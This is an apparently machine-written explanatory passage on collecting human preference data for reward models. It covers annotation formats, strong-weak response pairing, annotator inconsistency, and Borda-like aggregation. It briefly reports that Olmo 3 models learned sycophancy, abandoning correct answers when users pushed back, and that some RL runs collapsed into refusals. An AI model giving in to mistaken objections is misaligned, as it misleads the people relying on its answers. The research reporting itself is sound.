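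Real responses differ in many features at once, so when one response is better, it can be impossible to tell from the labels which features made it better. Suppose the better answer in every pair is correct, long and neatly formatted, while the worse one is none of these. If each feature adds to the reward, the labels determine only the sum of the three weights. A reward model that puts all the weight on length fits the data as well as one that puts it all on correctness, and length is much easier to detect. To separate length from correctness, collectors need some pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one.

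Verhoeven and colleagues found signs that reward models learn little from easy pairs that helps them judge new ones. Participants in PRISM rated each response, so the researchers could measure the margin between the two responses in a pair. Reward models became much more confident about wide-margin pairs in the training data, but a wide margin hardly helped on unseen pairs, except at the extremes. The researchers conclude that reward models use capacity to memorize easy comparisons when it would be better to memorize hard ones. This may be partly because their training loss for PRISM used the margins directly, although they saw a similar pattern in Community Alignment.

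Choosing pairs only because their texts look different doesn't help much. Two answers can be worded very differently and still be equal in everything an annotator cares about. Shen and colleagues compared the embeddings of the two responses in each pair and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, this often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

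### Asking one model for varied answers

The usual way to get several answers is to send a model the same prompt repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues tested whether answers produced this way vary as much as people's preferences do. They used two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion and deference to authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (such as economic and physical security) to self-expression values.

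The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose among four answers by Llama 3.3 70B. For most prompts, two answers came from opposite ends of one of these scales, one was balanced, and one was the model's default. In every country, people's average choices spread widely over both scales. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, all 21 landed almost entirely in the secular-rational, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of the people.

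Some of the spread among people must be chance, because each participant saw only about seven prompts per scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average of seven random choices among the three scored answers has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the 41% is not an exact share of people whom the models suit. This chance variation doesn't affect the finding that the models are uniform, which is what matters for collecting data. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one favored survival values in 30%. More random sampling did not reliably help, because it changes an answer's wording more than its values.

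Zhang and colleagues instead asked for all four answers in a single request, beginning "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The earlier answers are then in the model's context when it writes the next one, so it can make that one different. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

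To test whether this improves learning, they built three datasets from PRISM's prompts, with different responses in each. A GPT-4o judge labeled every pair as if it always preferred one of the four values. The researchers trained Llama models on each dataset, and the same judge compared the results with the original models. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate the preferred answers) followed by DPO:

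| Value that the labels favor | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model asked for varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Models learned much less from the responses of 21 models than from deliberately varied responses by a single model. Even secular-rational preferences, which the models' default answers already satisfy, were easier to learn when the candidate responses included answers that expressed other values. The single model's varied responses gave better results in every comparison that used fine-tuning, but the advantage was less consistent when examples were only placed in the prompt. In that setting, the 8B model did better on survival values with examples from the 21 models.

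The experiment tests the method under favorable conditions. The request for diverse values targets the same kind of difference that the judge assesses, and a simulated annotator with one fixed preference is much more consistent than a person. The win rates measure movement toward a value, not answer quality. In the reinforcement learning runs, models trained on independent answers tended to collapse into refusals, and some replied "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger KL penalty for these models, which makes the reinforcement learning comparison less even.

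Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour and worked in two waves in 2025. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with a written explanation. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from the request for variety and the fourth was a default answer. Requesting diverse values does not guarantee variety in other respects, such as accuracy or willingness to refuse.

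### Does the data have to come from the model being trained?

Asking a model for varied answers moves it away from how it normally answers. This conflicts with the common advice to use on-policy data, so that annotators compare the kind of answers the model being trained would write. Lambert calls using on-policy data an important assumption in collecting preference data but adds that the need for it is not well documented.

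The argument for on-policy data is that a reward model can't learn from labels how much to value a feature that both responses always share. Suppose one model always states its sources and another does so only sometimes. A reward model trained only on the first model's answers still gives that feature some weight, which depends on the reward model's pretraining and on whatever resembles sources in the data. When it compares answers from the second model, that arbitrary weight sometimes determines which one scores higher. The same problem can arise with a single model during RLHF as its answers drift away from those the annotators saw, which is a reason to collect new comparisons in rounds.

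A pool of models covers more features, but Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM predicted choices substantially worse when one model had written both responses, even for pairs in the training data. During reinforcement learning, all the responses come from one policy, so testing on pairs from different models can overstate how useful a reward model will be. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on responses from models absent from the training data.

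Recent results show that DPO can work well with data from other models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained six models from other families on preference data built for OLMo 2 1B, and all six improved on average. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they trained Tülu 3 8B on answers from two small Qwen models, its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. These gains are not directly comparable, because Llama 3.1 8B had already been through full post-training and Tülu 3 had only had supervised fine-tuning. But the Tülu 3 result shows that DPO can gain a lot from pairs in which neither answer comes from the model being trained.

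Data from other models can also do harm. In the same study, Tülu 3 got worse when it learned to prefer answers from a 72B Qwen model over those from the 32B or 14B version. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one teaches the model to avoid good behavior.

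### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

The Qwen result comes from a method that needs no annotator. A larger model writes one answer, a smaller model from the same family writes the other, and the larger model's answer always counts as preferred. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning because the model being trained learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers, even if neither is better than what it can already write.

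In an experiment that counted bold section headings, preference training taught Llama 3.2 3B whether to use more or fewer headings, but not how many. The model normally produced 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it through DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left the original average almost unchanged.

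The same mechanism can improve general ability. The standard Tülu 3 recipe, which uses answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, reaches an average score of 63.0. A recipe that pairs answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and always prefers the larger model's answer, reached 63.4. GPT-4o agreed with that preference in 80.5% of pairs, and relabeling the data with its judgments gave 62.9. Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance improved as the quality gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off.

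The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for its next open model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference data for the reasoning version as high-contrast pairs, and reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the data for the 7B Instruct version consists of 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B's answer is preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

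### When the author of a response becomes the signal

If the same model always wins, the reward model can fit the labels by recognizing the author. A short calculation shows that this is exactly what the Bradley-Terry loss asks for. Let C(y) be the probability that the strong model writes response y, and R(y) the probability that the weak one does. Given two responses, one from each model, Bayes' rule says that the chance that the strong model wrote y₁ is

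C(y₁)R(y₂) / [C(y₁)R(y₂) + C(y₂)R(y₁)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r(y) = log(C(y) / R(y)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the best-fitting reward for a response is the log of how much likelier the strong model is to write it than the weak one. Quality affects this reward only because strong models write good answers more often, and any other habit that distinguishes the two models affects it in the same way. A response that is twice as likely to come from the strong model has a reward of log 2. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective raises its probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, relative to a response that both models are equally likely to write. Real training stops far short of this, but the reward still pushes the policy in the same direction as in the experiment with headings.

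Curci and colleagues calculate how useful one such habit is for predicting labels. Suppose the strong model uses bold text in a fraction s of its answers and the weak model in a fraction t. The rule "prefer the answer with bold text" is right when only the strong model's answer has it, wrong when only the weak model's does, and a coin toss otherwise. Its accuracy, if s is at least t, is

1/2 + (s − t) / 2.

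With s = 70% and t = 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that. Bold text is a spurious feature here, meaning that it predicts the labels but isn't what the collectors want to reward. In a pool of many models, the model that uses more bold text sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the advantage of bold text tends to average out. The advantage remains if better models generally use more bold text. It can also remain within one kind of prompt, such as mathematics, even when the average over all prompts is zero.

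Curci and colleagues kept the prompts built for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the responses. The original data, from many models and an AI judge, raised that model's average score by 4.80 points. Datasets whose responses came from just one strong and one weak model changed it by −0.14 on average. For two of these datasets, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two models' answers to math problems apart using only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%, it scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for the other. The features did not include length. Training results were still poor for the OLMo 2 pairs, in which the two models wrote answers of similar length.

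They did not remove these formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that the differences caused the poor results is indirect. They also tested responses from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. It rose slightly for a third model and not at all for Mistral 7B. Using responses from more models thus seems to solve part of the problem, but the judged data still performed much better.

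These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose data from a single pair of models worked as well as judged data. The two groups used different pairs and trained different models, which may explain the disagreement. Even with a good benchmark average, a model may have picked up unwanted habits from the stronger model in the pair.

Blank and colleagues tested whether Olmo 3 models abandon correct answers when challenged. After a model answered a factual question correctly, they objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. It was 35% after training only on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model, and 0.6% when the labels on those pairs were reversed. The strong model, Qwen3 32B, gave in 22.5 times as often as the weak one. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected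 from the responses of 23 models produced less than half of the increase seen with the full dataset.

The pairs look harmless. Only 4% are multi-turn, and the researchers found none in which a model gives in to a mistaken objection. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had ranked as most responsible for the behavior had little effect. In 15 further training runs, the ratio between the rates at which the two response-writing models gave in predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76). Larger models usually give in more, so these runs cannot fully separate the effect of this habit from that of other differences between large and small models. Still, the results suggest that it is worth measuring whether two models differ in unwanted behavior before pairing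 them, which takes little effort.

### How many pairs, and which ones?

Adding data brings limited and uneven gains. Shen and colleagues found the largest benefit in PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the training set raised accuracy on similar pairs by 2.4 to 4.7% on average. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered performance. They recommend that people who release a dataset also report how well a model performs when trained on only 10 to 25% of it. More data can also strengthen unintended lessons. Blank and colleagues report that in the Olmo 3 strong-weak data, the rate of giving in rose with the number of pairs, at about the same pace as the model's ability to predict the labels.

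Shen and colleagues also flipped labels at random and conclude that reward models tolerate this until 30 to 40% are wrong. Random flips at these rates weaken a preference without reversing it. If annotators prefer A with probability q and a fraction f of labels is flipped, A wins in the data with probability f + (1 − 2f)q. For q = 90% and f = 30%, that is 66%, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, so it misses most of the damage. With 30% of labels flipped, models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but a model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. Random flips are also less harmful than errors in a consistent direction, such as the LMArena votes against refusals.

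Since labels are expensive, collectors would like to label only the most useful pairs. Lambert describes a common rule for answers that already have ratings, used for UltraFeedback, which pairs the best answer with a random worse one. This ensures a difference in quality but does not keep other features equal. The information formula suggests a more deliberate method. Collectors fit a reward model to a first batch, use it to estimate which unlabeled pairs would reveal most about the uncertain weights, and send those to the annotators next. The weekly batches in vendor contracts would allow this. But the estimates come from the reward model, so if it has learned to reward length instead of quality, its predictions may look certain on the very pairs that would correct it. Some of each batch should therefore be a random sample, or pairs chosen because a feature the collectors worry about, such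 as length, favors the worse answer.

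## How do the question, the scale and the instructions change the answers?

Once collectors have prompts and responses, they must decide what to ask annotators about them. The way they ask affects the labels they get. Two annotators with the same preferences can produce different labels if one chooses between two responses and the other scores each response alone.

| Format | What the annotator does | Advantage | Drawback |
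|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two responses | Needs no shared scale | Doesn't show whether either response is good |
| Rating | Scores each response alone, say from 1 to 7 | Gives a level that means something across prompts | People use the scale differently, and many scores are equal |
| Graded preference | Says how much better one response is | Separates small differences from large ones | People may disagree on what "much better" means |
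| Separate scores | Rates correctness, length and so on one by one | Gives a clue to why a response did well | Someone has to decide how to weigh the qualities |
| "Equal" or "neither" | Declines to pick a winner | Avoids arbitrary labels | Makes it easy to skip hard cases |

Lambert counts the effect of the interface, and of labeling for hours on end, among the open questions about preference data.

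### Rating and ranking the same responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant model. They converted the ratings into comparisons, counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. They checked these against the direct comparisons, in which annotators could also answer "equal". The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged, and on 58% of the roughly 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo judged.

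Most of this disagreement involves ties. In 45% of the human pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both produced a winner. They agreed on 40.6% of pairs, only a little more than the 33% expected by chance from unrelated answers with the same shares of ties and wins.

The format isn't the only possible cause, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo did both, but its ties were defined differently in each format. In the ratings, a tie was two identical scores. In the comparisons, it was a choice that flipped when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Pairs with conflicting labels also tended to be close in quality. It is less clear what people judged differently in the two formats. According to the paper's abstract, human annotators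 rated denser responses higher. In one of the paper's examples, however, the raters marked a response down for its density, and the people making comparisons liked it for the same reason.

More recently, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. Every expert both rated and compared the paintings in their genre, and the experts agreed with one another more when comparing. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments, and it tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

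Comparisons alone could not place paintings from different genres on one scale, so Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. Comparisons are probably also better for ordering texts and ratings better for setting a level, but judging a painting is quite unlike checking the facts in a long answer. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a format that draws everyone's attention to the same superficial feature would produce high agreement.

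The format used for evaluation can also change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. They then measured Alpaca's win rate, which is how often people preferred the chosen response to one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the two responses directly, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5.3 points and the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people rated each response alone, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained model.

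With 553 test prompts, the difference between 5.0 and 4.3 could easily be chance. More importantly, the large advantage of comparisons disappeared. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may overestimate the improvement, because anything peculiar to the format affects both steps.

### Ratings, preferences and reasons for the same pairs

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built a dataset to compare the formats on equal terms. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair of responses. They first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down why. They could declare both responses invalid but could not call them equal, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at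 small differences.

In this dataset the two formats matched well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. This is probably partly because annotators had just rated the responses and would have noticed if they contradicted themselves. Averaging several people's answers also removes noise. But the preferences still added information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

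Although annotators could not choose a tie, 22% of the samples still ended in one because the annotators disagreed and their average preference rounded to zero. The researchers dropped these, along with another 10% of tasks where the answers were far apart. Agreement rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this increase is automatic, because the procedure keeps the three most similar answers to each task and discards tasks on which people disagree. The 0.88 applies to the 7,118 remaining pairs and is little guide to how far people agree in general.

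The researchers tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. One is to subtract m from the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the model toward larger gaps for stronger preferences. The other is to multiply the loss by m:

loss = −m × log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. Suppose a response with some feature wins one comparison by "much better" and loses two by "slightly better", with everything else equal. If the strengths are ignored, the feature has lost two of three comparisons, and its best-fitting reward is log(1/2), or about −0.7. If they are counted, it has won 3 to 2, and its reward is log(3/2), or about 0.4.

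The team trained all the reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested them on RewardBench.

| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength subtracted from the gap | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength multiplying the loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength multiplying the loss | 93.7 |
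| Written justifications | 88.1 |

Ratings and preferences worked about equally well as long as the training used the strength of the preferences, and using both worked better than either alone. This suggests that collecting graded preferences but training only on which response won hurts performance, though the effect may be small. When the researchers trained a language model directly with DPO, multiplying the loss by preference strength raised its score on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, from 52.8 to 52.9.

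Ratings also let a developer discard every response below a chosen level of helpfulness, because a reward model trained on them predicts helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The scores from the best Bradley-Terry model, however, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark and are meaningful only when compared with other scores for the same prompt.

Annotators can also express the strength of a preference with a slider, or by saying which of two pairs is easier to judge. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead infers strength from information already collected with each answer, so it can use existing datasets.

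The written justifications were the least useful. A model that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1, while one that learned to output only the choice scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations, and that more structured explanations might help. But people may also be wrong about their reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the choice before asking for a justification. Some participants who did not report the swap justified the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice.

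### What the instructions tell annotators to like

*HelpSteer2-Preference* instructs annotators to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If the prompt doesn't ask for a particular format, they should prefer the better-formatted response, and if two responses are otherwise tied, the shorter one. When a question has no definite answer, they should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators tended to mark such responses down.

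A reward model trained on this data may therefore favor headings and lists partly because the collectors asked for them. Someone who analyzes the labels without seeing the instructions could easily mistake this for a bias of the annotators. Companies rarely publish their instructions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a preference came from the instructions or from the annotators.

The instructions also define the scale. Annotators should choose "much better" if one response is correct and the other is not, and "slightly better" only if both are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well. The strength of a label therefore mostly records what kind of difference the annotator saw, rather than how strongly they felt. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but the factor m in the loss then reflects the collectors' opinion about which faults matter most.

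Even detailed instructions leave room for interpretation. Under one set, annotators must penalize unnecessary detail, but in one of the worked examples an explanation of photosynthesis wins partly because it contains additional facts, so annotators still have to decide when extra detail is useful.

The option to reject both responses also affects what a reward model learns. In one example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and both responses are wrong. The annotator can mark the pair as invalid, and the researchers exclude that judgment. Without this option, the annotator would have to choose a wrong response, probably for a reason unrelated to the correct time.

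### Steering people toward the model's assumptions

Instructions usually describe what a good response looks like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an interface can also change how people turn their goals into choices, so that the choices fit the formula the learning algorithm assumes.

These were not language tasks. Participants first learned how a delivery vehicle on a grid earns and loses points, and then chose between pairs of short paths. The algorithm assumes that the chance of preferring path 1 is

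σ(s₁ − s₂),

which is the Bradley-Terry model with a score s for each path. This score can be the number of points the vehicle collected, or it can be minus the path's regret, which measures how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best available ones. The two can conflict. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket is usually a bad decision.

| Intervention | People per group | Choices moved toward points | Choices moved toward low regret |
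|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then collect choices in another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, not significantly |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people toward counting points. Asking which reflected better decision-making had little effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge the decisions. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to focus people on expected outcomes, but the significant shift was toward low regret. Rewording a question can change the answers, but the effect is hard to predict, and the groups were small, with nine or ten people each.

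In most of the experiments, steering the choices helped the algorithm learn a reward that led to good driving. We can't assume the same for chat answers, because most language model training treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between points and regret. The results may be more relevant to long conversations or to agents that take many actions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. This claim is easy to defend in a game, where the researchers assign the points and can check the result, but advice about a family conflict has no assigned points. If annotators know what they value and are unsure only whether to judge the advice or its likely outcome, a more precise question improves the measurement, but if they form their opinion while answering, the same question may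 change what they prefer. To find out which is happening, researchers would need evidence from outside the labeling task, such as whether people who received the preferred advice were still happy with it a month later.

Annotators may also change their answers to influence what a system learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

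### Answers without a stable preference

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine different people's answers. Their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times, because they had no real opinion but answered anyway.

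According to Ghafouri and colleagues, an annotator without an opinion produces a "non-attitude", which developers should drop or give less weight. An annotator may also form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. A different wording could then produce a different answer, so the remedy is to ask more carefully. Labels can also come from misunderstanding the task. An annotator with a genuine preference should give the same answer when the question is repeated or reworded.

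To find examples, the researchers searched PRISM for participants who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, and examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

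We can't tell from these shares how much of PRISM lacks a real preference, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. Classifying those cases also takes judgment, since someone who gives a greeting 10 points may have just seen a much better one. The paper's estimates of how common inconsistency is also vary widely. In the main text, 19.9% of PRISM's pairs with similar prompts have gaps of at least 15 points, while an appendix gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold. Since the threshold applies to the prompts, some of these pairs may contain different responses, which a consistent person could score differently.

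Ghafouri and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording with *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, people's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Inattention probably doesn't explain all of these differences, because the data excludes people who failed attention checks. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and two similar prompts may differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues created the prompts by rewriting each original request at 11 levels of harm.

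All of these data are scores. Comparisons could be more stable, because a person who gives both responses 15 points less on a bad day still ranks them in the same order. But there is some reason to doubt comparisons too. The participants in *Aligning to Illusions* agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. That figure compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one person would change their mind.

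### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked what happens when collectors filter out inconsistent people. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of the annotator's scores picked at random.

The ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones, but the ratio doesn't use repeated answers, and there can be good reasons for scores to vary within a theme. An annotator who gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about privacy 10 has a ratio of 0. Another who gives low scores to harmless questions and high scores to dangerous ones in both themes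 has a ratio of about 1, even if they would give the same scores again next week.

Annotators with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who vote on whether each prompt is harmful. According to the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators flipped the majority for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The main text puts this effect at 18.6%, but that figure appears to include the 11 prompts that flipped when only the less consistent half was kept. Because keeping either half flipped some majorities, part of the filter's effect may come from using fewer people. The annotators voted on prompts rather than choosing between responses, and the researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered data.

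A filter like this can remove real minority views. Li and colleagues treated disagreement about harm as information, and found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relation between the inconsistency ratio and such traits, so their filter probably wouldn't single out one of these groups. It would still remove many of the more lenient annotators, including people who have thought carefully about each case. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed, which has a similar drawback because some of those disagreements reflect real differences between people.

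Asking the same question twice is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each annotator needs 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable estimate.

Inconsistent answers don't always mean that an annotator has no preference. If an annotator prefers response A with probability p, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a reward gap of 1, p is 73% and the answers match only 61% of the time. For a gap of 2, they match 79% of the time. Collectors should therefore expect people to change their minds about close pairs, and compare annotators on pairs of similar difficulty. Filtering out inconsistent answers without accounting for difficulty would mostly remove close pairs, which provide evidence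 that some differences hardly matter.

Repeating questions also cannot reveal whether annotators understand them differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Each can give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, but the reward model will still learn from a mixture of answers to two different questions.

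## Whose preferences are learned when annotators disagree?

Careful annotators with clear preferences still disagree. A reward model gives each response a single score, so training it on everyone's choices resolves these disagreements, even if the developer never decided how.

### Error, ambiguity and different values

Two annotators can label the same pair differently because one made an error, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. The prompt may also be ambiguous, so the annotators interpret it differently. Or they may understand everything the same way but value different things.

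Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Someone who prefers 1963 hasn't made a mistake, and a more precise question would remove much of the disagreement. Better annotator training reduces errors, and clearer prompts reduce ambiguity, but neither makes people agree about values.

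Annotator error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that this study found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases to pure error.

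It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether annotators disagree because some made mistakes or because their preferences differ. If one response is clearly better and each of three annotators independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time, they will split two to one on 27% of such pairs. Three annotators picked at random will also split on 27% of pairs if nobody makes mistakes but 10% of people prefer the other response. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges this limit in its own data, which has three annotators per post.

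If the same annotators dissent on similar pairs, they are more likely to hold different values than to be making random mistakes. Collectors can check this only if they know who gave each label. Xu and colleagues therefore ask collectors to release individual labels. HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores, and its makers added the individual scores later.

### One reward ranks responses by average win rate

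Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators disagree, a single Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their pooled choices ranks responses by their average win rate against the other candidates. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any set of scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Their paper, *Distributional Preference Learning*, treats the annotator's identity as one example of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input.

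For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

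B gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If we remove C from the candidates, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A gets the higher reward even though nobody's preferences have changed.

To see why this happens, consider the point where the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest. A tiny change to any one reward makes no difference to the loss there, which gives, for every response a,

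sum over the other responses b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of the share who prefer a to b.

The left side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for a, and the right side is the sum of a's actual win rates. Predicted win rates rise with the reward, so a response with a higher reward must also have a higher average win rate.

Solving these equations for the example gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Training a policy on these rewards makes the error larger. With β at 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give A or B would give B in about 95% of those cases. Without C, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's, and the policy would give A 98% of the time.

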